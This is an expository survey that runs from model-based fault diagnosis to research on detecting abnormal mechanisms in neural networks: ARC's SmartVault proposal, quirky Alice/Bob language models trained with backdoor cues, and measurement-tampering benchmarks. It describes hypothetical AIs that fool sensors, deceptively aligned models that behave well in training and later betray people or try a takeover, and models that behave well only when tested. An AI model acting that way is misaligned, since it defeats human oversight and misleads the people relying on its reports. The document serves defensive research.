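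Draphys therefore has a second model that describes which parts are close enough to damage which others. It records the direction of possible damage, because a fan blade can cut a hydraulic line but not the other way around. The program can combine the two models to represent damage that jumps from the engine to the wing and then spreads through the hydraulic system in the ordinary way.

Abbott tested Draphys on eight real airliner accidents, using a model with about 40 components. Rules for known faults, which came from pilots, engine designers and past cases, diagnosed two of the accidents. Draphys can also search for the component where the trouble started without determining how it broke, and this method diagnosed seven. Five of those seven involved physical damage, and the rules had missed all five.

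Eight accidents is a small sample, and Abbott had used four of them to design the program. But it missed only one, so it must have diagnosed at least three of the four she had set aside. Her standard for success was also lenient, because the right component only had to be among the suspects, and some accidents had four suspects.

The accident Draphys missed was an engine failure in a heavy rainstorm. The engine had taken in a massive amount of water, but Draphys identified the combustor and the turbine as possible causes. Its model could not attribute a failure to something that entered the engine from outside.

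### Working parts that fail together

An inspector can find a solder bridge or a severed hydraulic line, but hidden interaction faults leave no such physical evidence. Kuhn and de Kleer use this term in *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models* for faults in which every component meets its specification but the system still fails.

In their candy factory example, a wrapping machine leaves a tiny rip that no customer would mind, and a boxing machine has a small protrusion that doesn't harm intact wrappers. Sometimes the protrusion catches the rip and destroys the candy bar. A conventional program might blame both machines, but the factory only needs to fix one of them.

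Kuhn and de Kleer's other example is Mars Polar Lander, one of the lost missions that Williams used to argue for unknown modes. Most likely, a touch sensor produced a brief spike when a leg deployed, which the software registered as a landing. The lander shut off its engine about 40 meters above the ground. An unknown mode for each component would not describe this well, because the failure came from how the leg, the sensor and the software interacted.

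Their worked example is a circuit with two AND gates, A and B, followed by an inverter, C. An AND gate outputs a 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so when every input to the circuit is 1, the inverter should output a 0, but it outputs a 1. A technician tests A, B and C separately, and each gives the right answer. If a conventional program assumes that faults are steady, these tests rule out all three components and leave no diagnosis. If it allows intermittent faults, it diagnoses one of the three as failing now and then. Kuhn and de Kleer suggest instead that two gates may both be slow but within specification, so that the circuit fails only when their delays add up.

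Modelers can't list every possible interaction in advance, because these faults are troublesome when nobody has thought of them. There are also too many to list. If any group of components can have an interaction fault, and several such faults can be present at once, the number of possible diagnoses for n components grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. For ten components, it has more than 300 digits.

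Kuhn and de Kleer instead add the same general rules to every model. They extend the abnormality predicate to groups, so that AB({A, C}) means that A and C interact abnormally. They don't specify what such an interaction does, so it works like an unknown mode for a group of components. Two rules keep it from explaining any observation whatsoever.

One rule makes the program consider simpler explanations first:

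AB({A, C}) → ¬AB({A}) ∧ ¬AB({C})

If A and C have an interaction fault, neither is faulty by itself. If a larger group has one, none of its components is faulty by itself and no smaller group within it has an interaction fault.

The other rule gives each observation a scope, the set of components that could have influenced it. An abnormal interaction can excuse an unexpected result only if all the components involved are within its scope. The measurement of the whole circuit becomes

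obs ∨ AB({A, B}) ∨ AB({A, C}) ∨ AB({B, C}) ∨ AB({A, B, C})

where obs is the original observation. A test of a single gate has only one component in its scope, so no interaction can excuse its result.

With these additions, the program no longer runs out of diagnoses. It prefers small groups, so it reports three possible faults: an interaction between A and B, between B and C, or between A and C. The last is the true fault. This three-gate circuit is the paper's only test, and Kuhn and de Kleer leave the efficient implementation to another paper.

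The scope is a weak point because the program derives it from the model's connections. In Davis's adder, the model has no path from slice 4 to the digit that slice 2 outputs. If the program treats each output digit as a separate observation, slice 4 is outside the scope of the wrong digit in the first test. The program would then search only for interactions among slices 0 to 2 and their inputs, so the bridge to slice 4 could not be a candidate. Treating the whole sum as one observation would bring slice 4 back into scope, along with every other slice.

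### A printer with many paper paths

Interaction faults are easier to find in a machine that can use its parts in different combinations. Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu wrote *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults* with such a machine in mind, an experimental printing press at the research center PARC. It contains four printers and many small paper-handling modules, so that it can keep printing when some of them fail or jam. Each sheet follows a route through some of the modules and comes out good or bad, so it tests one combination of them.

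Like Davis, Kuhn and colleagues begin with the simplest assumptions: there is only one fault, it is steady, and it is not an interaction. They give an example with three modules:

| Route | Result |
|---|---|
| A, B | bad |
| B, C | good |
| A | good |

If faults are steady, the two good sheets show that all three modules work. Allowing several faults at once doesn't help, because no module can then be faulty. The program must give up one of the other two assumptions, so either one of A and B fails intermittently, or the two interact. More sheets could help distinguish these possibilities, but not always quickly, because an interaction can also be intermittent, as it is when the candy wrapper catches only some of the time.

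A longer example, with five modules A to E, shows how a program that ignores interactions can diagnose a working module as broken. After six sheets, A has worked alone and A and C have worked together, which clears both, but the route A, B, C has failed. The program then concludes that B is broken, whereas a version that includes interaction faults treats B only as the most likely fault. The ninth sheet passes through B alone and comes out good, and the tenth passes through A and B and comes out bad, so this version concludes that A and B interact. It has also found a separate fault in D.

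In the example, the program can send a sheet through any combination of modules, including B alone. A real printer has fewer routes. According to the abstract, the method was demonstrated on the press, but the paper gives only small worked examples and no measurements from the press. Kuhn and de Kleer say interaction faults are "surprisingly common" in copiers and printers, but give no count.

### The assumptions behind "no fault models needed"

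Struss lists six assumptions behind component-based diagnosis:

- The device has a fixed, well-specified set of components.
- Its structure is known and doesn't change.
- It is well designed, so it does what its owner wants if every component works.
- Only faults in the known components cause trouble.
- No fault changes the structure.
- A fault is either present or absent, with nothing in between.

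De Kleer and Williams's claim that explicit fault models are not needed holds for how a broken component behaves. But the assumptions about components and structure amount to a fault model for the whole device. Under these assumptions, every fault must lie inside a listed part, and its effects can spread only along listed connections. An engineer can at least list a circuit's parts and connections, but a neural network has no designed parts list.

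These assumptions restrict where a program can locate a fault, but they interfere less with detecting one. Anyone who knows that 21 + 19 is 40 can see that the adder is faulty without having heard of solder bridges. Detection depends more on the assumption that the system is well designed, as Struss shows with a simplified real case.

The operators of a drinking-water plant found too much dissolved iron in the water and knew of no source for it. The reservoir's sediment contained solid iron. The bottom layer of water had turned acidic, probably because of an algal bloom, and dissolved the iron. The iron then rose toward the surface and entered the plant, where the treatment did not remove enough of it.

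No component had failed. Algae and dissolving iron are natural, so the observations don't contradict a correct model of the reservoir. They contradict only the legal limit on iron, which is a goal people set. A program can detect the problem only if someone has given it that goal separately.

Heller and Struss's program for such cases, G+DE, models processes instead of components. It assumes that no other process affects the iron level, but it can retract that assumption. When the measurements contradict it, the program searches a library for processes that could add iron, then for the conditions each process requires, such as acidic water. It can therefore introduce iron in the sediment that nobody had put in the model, but only if the library already contains the process that dissolves it. The program also considers only one moment at a time. If the algae have died off by the time someone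 takes a sample, their absence contradicts the correct explanation, so the program rejects that explanation.

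## A guarded diamond: a proposal to flag abnormal reasons inside a neural network

At the drinking-water plant, no component had failed, but a measurement revealed the iron. A problem is harder to detect when every measurement shows what the owner wants to see. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that develops methods for analyzing neural networks from the inside, has studied this harder case since 2021 using a story about a diamond in a vault.

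### An AI that could fool the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protect a diamond from robbers. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the machinery, so they train an AI to do it. The core of the AI is a predictor, a neural network that takes the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

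Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might trap the robber, while another might let the robber leave with the diamond and make the camera show a false image. If both lead to the same video, the search has no basis for ranking the first above the second.

More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them because a sophisticated enough plan might fool every camera. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

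The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, or it couldn't predict the images that follow. So researchers could train a second output, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using simple cases where people know the answer. But two reporters would fit this training data. One accurately translates the predictor's information into an answer, and the other predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contain no such cases.

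### The proposal in steps

In 2022, ARC turned to a method that doesn't need a reporter. Paul Christiano described it in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, where ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge". It has five steps:

1. Collect a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there.
2. Find an explanation of why the network predicts those images.
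3. Take a new input for which the network again predicts that the diamond will appear.
4. Check whether the same explanation accounts for this prediction.
5. If it doesn't, flag the input.

The explanation has to describe how the network's weights turn inputs into predictions. The network also makes these predictions because training rewarded accuracy, but that reason would apply equally to an accurate prediction of a doctored image.

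Suppose the diamond normally appears on camera because the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image doesn't change, but this explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms has changed. Christiano argues that the explanation wouldn't apply even if the fake were a perfect replica. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, whereas here a large disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement behind. If the diamond stays on camera for the normal reason, he thinks we could reasonably define that as the robber not having stolen it.

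The method should flag an input only if the network processes it in an unusual way, whether or not the input itself is odd.

### Two sensors and one diamond

A toy case with invented probabilities shows what an explanation is supposed to do. The diamond is present 90% of the time. A pressure plate under the diamond and a camera are each right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each sensor therefore reads "present" in 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 89.2% of cases.

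If the two readings had nothing to do with each other, both would be "present" in 0.892² = 79.6% of cases. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.99² + 0.1 × 0.01² = 88.2%. The diamond explains the difference of 8.6 percentage points, because both sensors respond to it. Statisticians call this difference the covariance of the readings, and here it equals the variance of the diamond's presence times the square of the difference that the diamond makes to each sensor:

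0.9 × 0.1 × (0.99 − 0.01)² = 0.0864

Suppose a robber takes the diamond, puts a photograph in front of the camera and leaves a weight on the plate. Both sensors read "present", as they do on most days. But with the diamond gone, that pair of readings has a probability of only 0.01² = 0.01% under the explanation. The explanation doesn't account for the readings, so the detector should flag the case.

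The difficulty is detecting that the diamond is gone. From the readings alone, anyone using these probabilities would be 99.999% sure that it was there. The detector therefore has to use the predictor's internal activity, where nobody has labeled the part that represents the diamond. That part is specified by hand in the toy case, but the explanation has to identify it in a real network.

### What counts as an explanation

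GDE derived its predictions by logic from the circuit's design. Christiano doesn't expect anyone to prove that a large network's weights keep diamonds in place, so he wants a weaker argument. A *heuristic argument* treats quantities as independent until someone gives a reason they aren't. In the toy case, assuming independence gives an estimate of 79.6%, and accounting for the diamond corrects it to 88.2%. A further reason, such as a power supply that both sensors share, could change the estimate again.

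*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center, gives a mathematical example. Suppose we want to estimate what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. We check 100 of them at random and find that 60 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 60%. A heuristic estimator presumes that the unchecked numbers split evenly and are unrelated to the checked ones, so its estimate stays at 50%, plus about one part in a hundred million.

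Winer treats evidence this way, stubborn as it seems, to avoid assuming that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. A network that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass any number of tests, but an analysis of its weights might still show how it would behave when it isn't being tested.

Such an explanation doesn't have to be readable by people. In the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives the example of a network that plays chess. An explanation of the network should let us predict how often it wins without playing the games, but would not teach anyone the rules of chess.

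The definition remains incomplete. In 2022, Christiano wrote that ARC had no adequate notion of "explanation", and named causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, as a possible alternative. In 2026, Winer conceded that ARC still had no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for the estimates it wants.

### How much tampering the trusted set may contain

If robbers sometimes fooled the cameras while people were collecting the trusted set, then tampering is one of the reasons the diamond appears on camera in that set. The best explanation of the set would include tampering, so a simple check would pass every later case of it.

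To deal with this, the Alignment Research Center proposes choosing a number ε larger than the share of tampering in the set and treating the explanation as a collection of separate reasons. A group of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the cases. For each new input, the program finds the plausibly good group that explains it least well, and flags the input if that group fails to explain it.

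Suppose the diamond appeared safe in 99.6% of the trusted cases because nobody tried to steal it, in 0.3% because a guard stopped a robber, and in 0.1% because a robber tampered with the sensors without anyone noticing.

| ε | Reasons the program can leave out | New case: guard stops a robber | New case: tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | None | Passes | Passes |
| 0.2% | Tampering | Passes | Flagged |
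| 0.5% | Guard, tampering or both | Flagged | Flagged |

Only the middle setting gives the right answer in both cases, and it exists only because the guard succeeds more often than tampering goes unnoticed. If the two rates were swapped, any ε large enough to catch the tampering would also flag the guard. The modeler also has to choose ε without knowing how often tampering went unnoticed, much as Sherlock's users had to guess the prior for an unknown mode.

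The method also requires each reason to be a whole mechanism. If the program could pick out individual cases, it could always leave out the current one, so it would flag everything.

Christiano considers the false alarms from this procedure mild. In his extreme example, there are a billion equally common reasons and ε is one in a billion, so the program can leave out any single reason and cannot distinguish a harmless one from tampering. A smaller ε would fix that, if the trusted set were clean enough. The AI could also choose plans that draw on the reasons about as often as they occurred in the trusted set.

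### How far this resembles a weak fault model

The proposal shares the main attraction of a weak fault model, because nobody has to think of the photograph and the weight in advance, just as nobody had to list the ways a multiplier can break. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the approach as flagging behavior that deviates from expected patterns, without assuming what triggers it. The proposal differs from a weak fault model in most other respects.

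| | GDE on the adder and multiplier circuit | Proposed detector for the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Description of faults | None | None |
| Source of "normal" | The design | A trusted set of inputs |
| Available measurements | A few wires, each with a known meaning | Every internal value, mostly without a known meaning |
| Reason for an alarm | A value that contradicts the design | A good-looking output that the usual reasons don't explain |
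| Harmless novelty | No alarm | Possible alarm |
| Good-looking output | Proves nothing about the components | Passes if the usual reasons explain it |

The vault detector is meant for cases where a correct result masks errors, as when the errors from M2 and M3 cancel out in G. GDE could find those errors once someone measured the wire Y, because the design specifies the correct value of Y. Researchers can read every value inside a network without a probe, but they have no design that specifies what those values should be.

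Mistakes about what is normal also affect the two methods differently. GDE reported a nonexistent fault when the drawing of a healthy circuit was wrong, while the detector can miss real tampering if the trusted set contains more tampering than the modeler allowed for.

M1's rule, X = A × C, covers every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has ever entered, but an explanation learned from the trusted set covers only the mechanisms that operated in it. This makes the proposal more like a strong model than it first appears, since both rely on a closed list, although the proposal lists normal mechanisms rather than faults. A strong model with a missing entry may judge a broken part healthy, whereas a missing entry in the vault's explanation causes a false alarm, which is the safer mistake as long as people keep responding to the alarms.

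The detector offers no diagnosis, so it avoids the absurd diagnoses that were a problem for weak fault models. It doesn't need to work out which neuron is at fault, and there may not be one. Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, expects deception to depend on how a network's parts interact, like the faults that Kuhn and de Kleer found in machines whose parts all worked.

### A defense that nobody has seen before

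Christiano himself raised the problem of harmless novelty. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because the AI stops a robber with a clever defense, or because someone has tampered with the sensors. If the trusted set contained no robberies, a detector might rate the clever defense as abnormal as the tampering.

When paulfchristiano (2022) posted the proposal on the AI Alignment Forum, a commenter, Vaniver, objected that in the typical important case we *want* things done for unusual reasons. The objection is serious because people would build such an AI partly to find defenses that they couldn't think of.

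Christiano replies that an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people and reduce some risks, and that in some applications it may be enough to send every unfamiliar case to a human for review. He puts more hope in using the two sensors to locate the diamond.

A clever defense affects the camera and the plate by keeping the diamond in place. The photograph and the weight each affect one sensor without involving the diamond. Christiano therefore also requires the explanation for a new input to account for each sensor's reading taken alone. Among the explanations that do this, the program looks for the one that accounts for the least *agreement* between the sensors.

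With the clever defense, any explanation of either reading must include the fact that the defense kept the diamond safe. The diamond's presence then explains why the readings agree, as it did in the trusted set. With tampering, an explanation can include the photograph and the weight but leave out the robber's plan, which is the reason they match. That leaves the agreement unexplained, so the program flags the case.

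ARC mostly set this idea aside until it had a working definition of explanation. In his comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls his ideas for pointing to a diamond's presence as the cause of certain observations "far from a complete story".

David Matolcsi, who worked at the center until January 2025, became very skeptical of the agenda and explained why in the series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). He expects false alarms even when a robber brings a slightly different drilling machine, while his former colleagues expected them only in more outlandish situations. He doubts that this disagreement means much, because nobody has an algorithm that either prediction could apply to. One of the center's researchers replied that false alarms were among the objections that worried them most, too.

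### A composite number that passes for a prime

The proposal also assumes that tampering leaves a detectable difference inside the network. Christiano examines that assumption in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, using a test for prime numbers.

The Fermat test takes a number n, picks a random smaller number a, and checks whether aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. Every prime passes, and most composite numbers fail after a try or two. But a few composites, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its factors, all divide 560.

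So a number can pass the test for two different reasons, and the result doesn't show which. Christiano compares passing the test to a sensor showing smiling people, and Carmichael numbers to tampering. Someone who defines primes by the Fermat test and searches for a "prime" with some further rare property might get a Carmichael number every time.

Better tests exist, such as the Rabin–Miller test. If 561 were prime, a number's square could leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 561 only if the number itself left a remainder of 1 or 560. But 67² is 4,489, which also leaves a remainder of 1, so 561 is composite. The Rabin–Miller test looks for such numbers by repeatedly halving the exponent, and for a = 2 it finds 67 at the second step.

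This supports the hope that different mechanisms can always be told apart, and in 2022 Christiano knew of no clear counterexample. But mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they had the better ones, and he saw no obvious way to get from it to a better test automatically. A network might likewise learn to predict the sensors without anyone being able to train a detector for tampering. He gave about a 20% chance that some precise version of the hope is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

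If it is false, mechanistic anomaly detection can't work on its own. Christiano argues that the problem would extend well beyond this method, because asking the network questions or interpreting its internals also depends on recognizing tampering. His suggested fallbacks include making the sensors so robust that tampering is harder than guarding the diamond, and showing that an AI capable of tampering must "know" that it is doing so, in a sense still to be defined.

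### A betrayal for the usual reason

Christiano also hoped the method would catch *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training only because that serves some other goal. In the Alignment Research Center's example, a model's goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. It predicts videos accurately in training because it must do so to survive, but once deployed, it gives false answers that help a robot rebellion.

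Matolcsi objects that such a model might betray people for its usual reason. It chooses whatever action best serves its long-term goal, both in training and afterward, so that goal explains both its behavior in training and the betrayal. If we define the usual reason narrowly enough to exclude the betrayal, we may again flag harmless novelties.

Christiano partly answers this in his original post. In training, the model's decision to be honest stays fixed and its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, whereas during the rebellion they vary because its strategy does. He hopes these count as different mechanisms even if they use the same parts of the network. Whether they do depends on how finely an explanation separates reasons, so the dispute again depends on the missing definition.

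Another of Matolcsi's objections concerns facts that have no deeper explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words appear together in its training data, and any explanation of the prediction has to include that regularity as a given. But if explanations can include such regularities, they might also include "this model always behaves well when asked to" as a given, which would hide what the detector should examine.

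In 2026, ARC gave a more definite reply in the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. It no longer accepts unexplained facts about a computation, only unexplained facts about the data that come from outside, and it prefers simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes few parameters to state, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC admits that separating facts about the data from facts about the computation still takes work, and nobody has yet tested the separation on a trained network.

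### The proposal's place in ARC's work in 2026

Winer's overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists mechanistic anomaly detection as the only optional ingredient of ARC's plan and describes it as mostly on hold for now. Speaking for himself, Winer writes that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture", although many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

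ARC now focuses on estimating how often a network would do something catastrophic, without waiting for it to happen in a test. This requires a definition of "catastrophic" but not of "the usual reason". For example, an estimator might give the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. Christiano expects this probability to jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model could also fool the investigators. That exception is the vault problem, which he accepts ARC will eventually have to return to.

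Both lines of work depend on finding explanations, which *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had already identified as the step most likely to fail. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks it very likely that every behavior of a network has a good explanation. He sees a less than 50% chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it has tried.

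Researchers can test the idea before the theory is worked out. Christiano's 2022 post suggests training a network to do an ordinary task but giving it a backdoor, which makes it respond differently to a hidden cue. The detector receives examples without the cue, then has to determine whether the cue caused the network's response to a new input. The experimenter trained both responses into the network, so they can easily check the detector's answer. In a harder version, the defender has to commit to a detection method before an attacker decides how to hide the backdoor.

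## Language models trained to answer wrongly on cue: tests of detectors that see only normal behavior

Christiano's backdoor test needs a network with a known abnormal behavior. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced 96 such networks, called quirky models. Each is a language model that answers questions correctly if the prompt names a character called Alice and makes systematic errors if the prompt names Bob.

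### One network, two characters

Mallen and colleagues took eight existing language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They prepared 12 sets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned each model on each set, meaning they continued its training on those questions. In the training data, the answers attributed to Alice were true, and those attributed to Bob followed a faulty but plausible rule.

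| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum right? | Yes if the first digit is one too high and the rest is correct |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes if its longitude is east |
| Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| Is this person the author of this book? | Yes if the first name is right |

Bob says yes when asked whether 21 + 19 is 50, and no when asked whether it is 40. When the proposed sum is 43, Alice and Bob both say no. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to catch cases like this last one, in which Bob gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

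The detector may use the network's internal activity on a trusted set, which contains only easy questions (the easiest quarter of a question set) in prompts that name Alice. It then has to score hard questions (the hardest quarter), some with Alice's name and some with Bob's. The hard questions are new to the detector even when they name Alice, so it will fail if it flags everything unfamiliar. Alice's hard questions serve the same purpose as the clever defense in the vault.

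### The simplest detector

A *Mahalanobis detector* describes normal activity by its average and its spread:

1. Run the network on the trusted set and record a list of internal values, x, for each input.
2. Compute the mean μ of these lists and their covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each value and a measure of how each pair of values varies together.
3. For a new input, compute D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).
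4. Flag the input if D² is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose there are only two internal values, which vary independently with means of 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25. The formula becomes D² = x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.25. The point (3, 0) scores 9/4 = 2.25, and the point (0, 2) scores 4/0.25 = 16. The second point is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, but it is four standard deviations away, while the first is one and a half. If the trusted values follow a bell curve, about a third of trusted inputs score above 2.25 and about 1 in 3,000 score above 16.

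The covariance matters when values move together. For example, two sensors that usually agree might give readings that each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. The point (1, 1) then scores about 1, but (1, −1) scores 20, although neither value is unusual by itself.

A high score proves nothing by itself. It only means that few trusted inputs produced such values.

The covariance matrix Σ is also hard to estimate. One layer of a model may have 4,096 internal values, which gives Σ more than 8 million distinct entries, while a trusted set may have only a few thousand examples. Mallen and colleagues used far fewer values. For each layer, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict Alice's answers to easy questions from the layer's activity. For each new question, the detector uses only each probe's confidence in the answer, which is one number per layer, or a few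 dozen in total.

### A near-perfect score with two explanations

Researchers usually report such results as an AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Mallen and colleagues' detectors averaged 0.94 across the five kinds of probe trained with labels. The 0.95 in the paper's abstract matches the best two kinds. Scores were close to 1 on most question sets but lower on three, about authors, capital cities and science, where the models behaved much the same for both characters.

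The detectors may have picked up the faulty rule itself. In Bob's prompts, the probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the true answer, while some of those on later layers followed the model's output. The true answer and the output agree on the trusted questions, so a disagreement would stand out like the point (1, −1). This can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors scored close to 1 on all of Bob's hard questions, including those where his rule gives the right answer.

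The other possibility is that the detector responded to the name. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could separate them perfectly by responding to an unfamiliar name, without using any information about how the network reached its answer. The names also differed in the three weaker question sets, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule out that the name helped.

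### Sixteen names for each character

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the second explanation by replacing Alice and Bob with 16 names each. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names. The test set used the other twelve and twelve Bob-like names, so all the test names were new to the detector.

They fine-tuned two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral's raw activations, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition, and often made it much worse on the other tasks. Part of the detector's earlier success had therefore come from the name. This comparison used raw activations instead of probe outputs, so it doesn't show how much the name contributed to Mallen and colleagues' 0.94.

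The results varied widely by task. The table gives the AUROC for one detector, the *local outlier factor*, which compares an input's distances from its nearest trusted neighbors with those neighbors' distances from their own nearest neighbors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 (quirk not learned) | 1.000 |
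| City population | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.583 (quirk not learned) |
| Review sentiment | 0.658 | 0.488 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.572 (quirk not learned) |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.513 | 0.558 (quirk not learned) |

Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. In their tests, this detector averaged 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, though it scored 0.915 on a squaring task with Llama.

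Llama's average understates the detector's performance. On three of the tasks where the detector failed, Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently in the test questions, so there was little to detect. The paper says that such cases were excluded, but the published average can be reproduced only by including them. On the five tasks that both models learned (addition, subtraction, multiplication, population and sentiment), the averages are 0.93 for Mistral and 0.80 for Llama. The detector still failed on Llama's population and sentiment tasks, where the model did change its behavior.

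Mistral's modular addition is the opposite case. The model's behavior hardly differed between the two groups of names, yet the detector separated them almost perfectly. The detector may have been reacting to the names themselves, or the network may have encoded which kind of character was in the prompt without this affecting its answers. A useful control would be a model fine-tuned on the same prompts with correct answers for every character. If a detector still separated the two groups, it would be responding to the input rather than to a changed mechanism.

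Johnston and colleagues also divided the test questions by whether the two characters give the same answer. Most detectors did about equally well on both kinds. For example, the local outlier factor on Mistral scored 0.841 where the answers agree and 0.807 where they differ. So the detectors were not just responding to signs of a wrong answer in the network's internals. But the comparison can't show whether they responded to the faulty rule or to the name, because both are present in both kinds of question.

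Two of the tasks also had a severe accidental shift between easy and hard questions. In the science task, more than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had "false". The Mahalanobis detector on Llama scored 0.365 on this task, worse than guessing, which means it usually rated normal questions as stranger than anomalous ones. Such shifts don't always do this much harm. The population task had a similar one, and the score on Mistral was still 0.987.

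### Which internal values to measure

Detectors that read activations tended to succeed and fail together, even when they used different scoring rules. Across tasks and layers, the success of the Mahalanobis detector had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of a detector based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoder-based detector counts active features that were never seen in the trusted set.

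Johnston and colleagues got a more independent signal from *attribution*. For each attention head, a unit that passes information between words, they estimated how much the answer would change if the head's activity were replaced by its average. Attribution comes closer to measuring a mechanism because it records which parts of the network matter for the answer, not just which are active.

On the implication task with Mistral, the local outlier factor's detection score rose from 0.513 with activations to 0.957 with attribution. On the sentiment task, it fell from 0.658 to 0.432. The averages over all tasks were nearly equal for Mistral, at 0.846 and 0.850. Attribution did slightly worse on Llama. Simply joining the two lists of values did not improve detection.

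Some other detectors performed badly. One rephrased the question with a hint that the answer was no and measured how much the model's answer shifted. It averaged 0.506 on Mistral, about the same as guessing.

Detectors did best when they could see the test questions without labels. The *quantum entropy* method, which looks for directions in which the new activity varies more than the trusted activity did, averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This approach doesn't help when the first anomaly has to be caught. Johnston and colleagues compare it to a low-stakes situation in which people collect anomalies as they arise and use them to improve the detector.

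### A vault written in Python

A person could check a quirky model's wrong answers, but in the vault problem every measurement looks right. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four sets of test cases with the vault problem's structure, one of them a literal version of the vault.

The vault is a short Python program with a list that contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code, and the program then prints three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's description includes the word "Diamond". In one case, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the functions that report the shine and the description. All three measurements then indicate that the diamond is still there, even though it is gone.

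Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements from the code. The detector must use that model's internal activity to separate *real positives*, where every measurement is good and the diamond is safe, from *fake positives*, where every measurement is good and the diamond is gone. It has 5,000 trusted examples without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives that are not marked as such.

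Roger and colleagues point out that this differs from ordinary anomaly detection because the detector can use the untrusted examples to learn what harmless novelty looks like.

Two of their methods did best with a model of 350 million parameters:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* uses cases in which the measurements disagree, such as good shine but bad hardness. Disagreement suggests that someone tampered and only partly succeeded. A probe learns to separate these cases from the trusted ones, in the hope that fully successful tampering has similar internal signs. Its AUROC was 0.93.
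- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to separate trusted cases with good measurements from untrusted ones with good measurements. It assumes that the probe will be more confident about the fake positives because they are stranger. Its AUROC was 0.91.

These methods worked about as well on kinds of actions that Roger and colleagues had left out of the training data. That is encouraging for detecting faults nobody listed, although the omitted actions came from the same handwritten collection as the rest.

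In another check, replacing the Python keywords and common words with arbitrary letters barely changed the results. Roger and colleagues took this as a hint that the models mostly rely on patterns unrelated to their knowledge of Python. The probes may therefore detect suspicious-looking text rather than a missing diamond.

The methods did worse on the other three sets of test cases. In one, the task is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is correct. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. No method beat the simple baselines on this set. A wrong program can fail some tests without tampering, so disagreement among the measurements is weak evidence of tampering. The model also predicted the test results poorly.

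The tampering in this study came from fixed templates or written scenarios, and nobody tried to make it evade the detectors. Roger and colleagues left it to later work to train an AI that benefits from avoiding detection.

### Detectors from 2026

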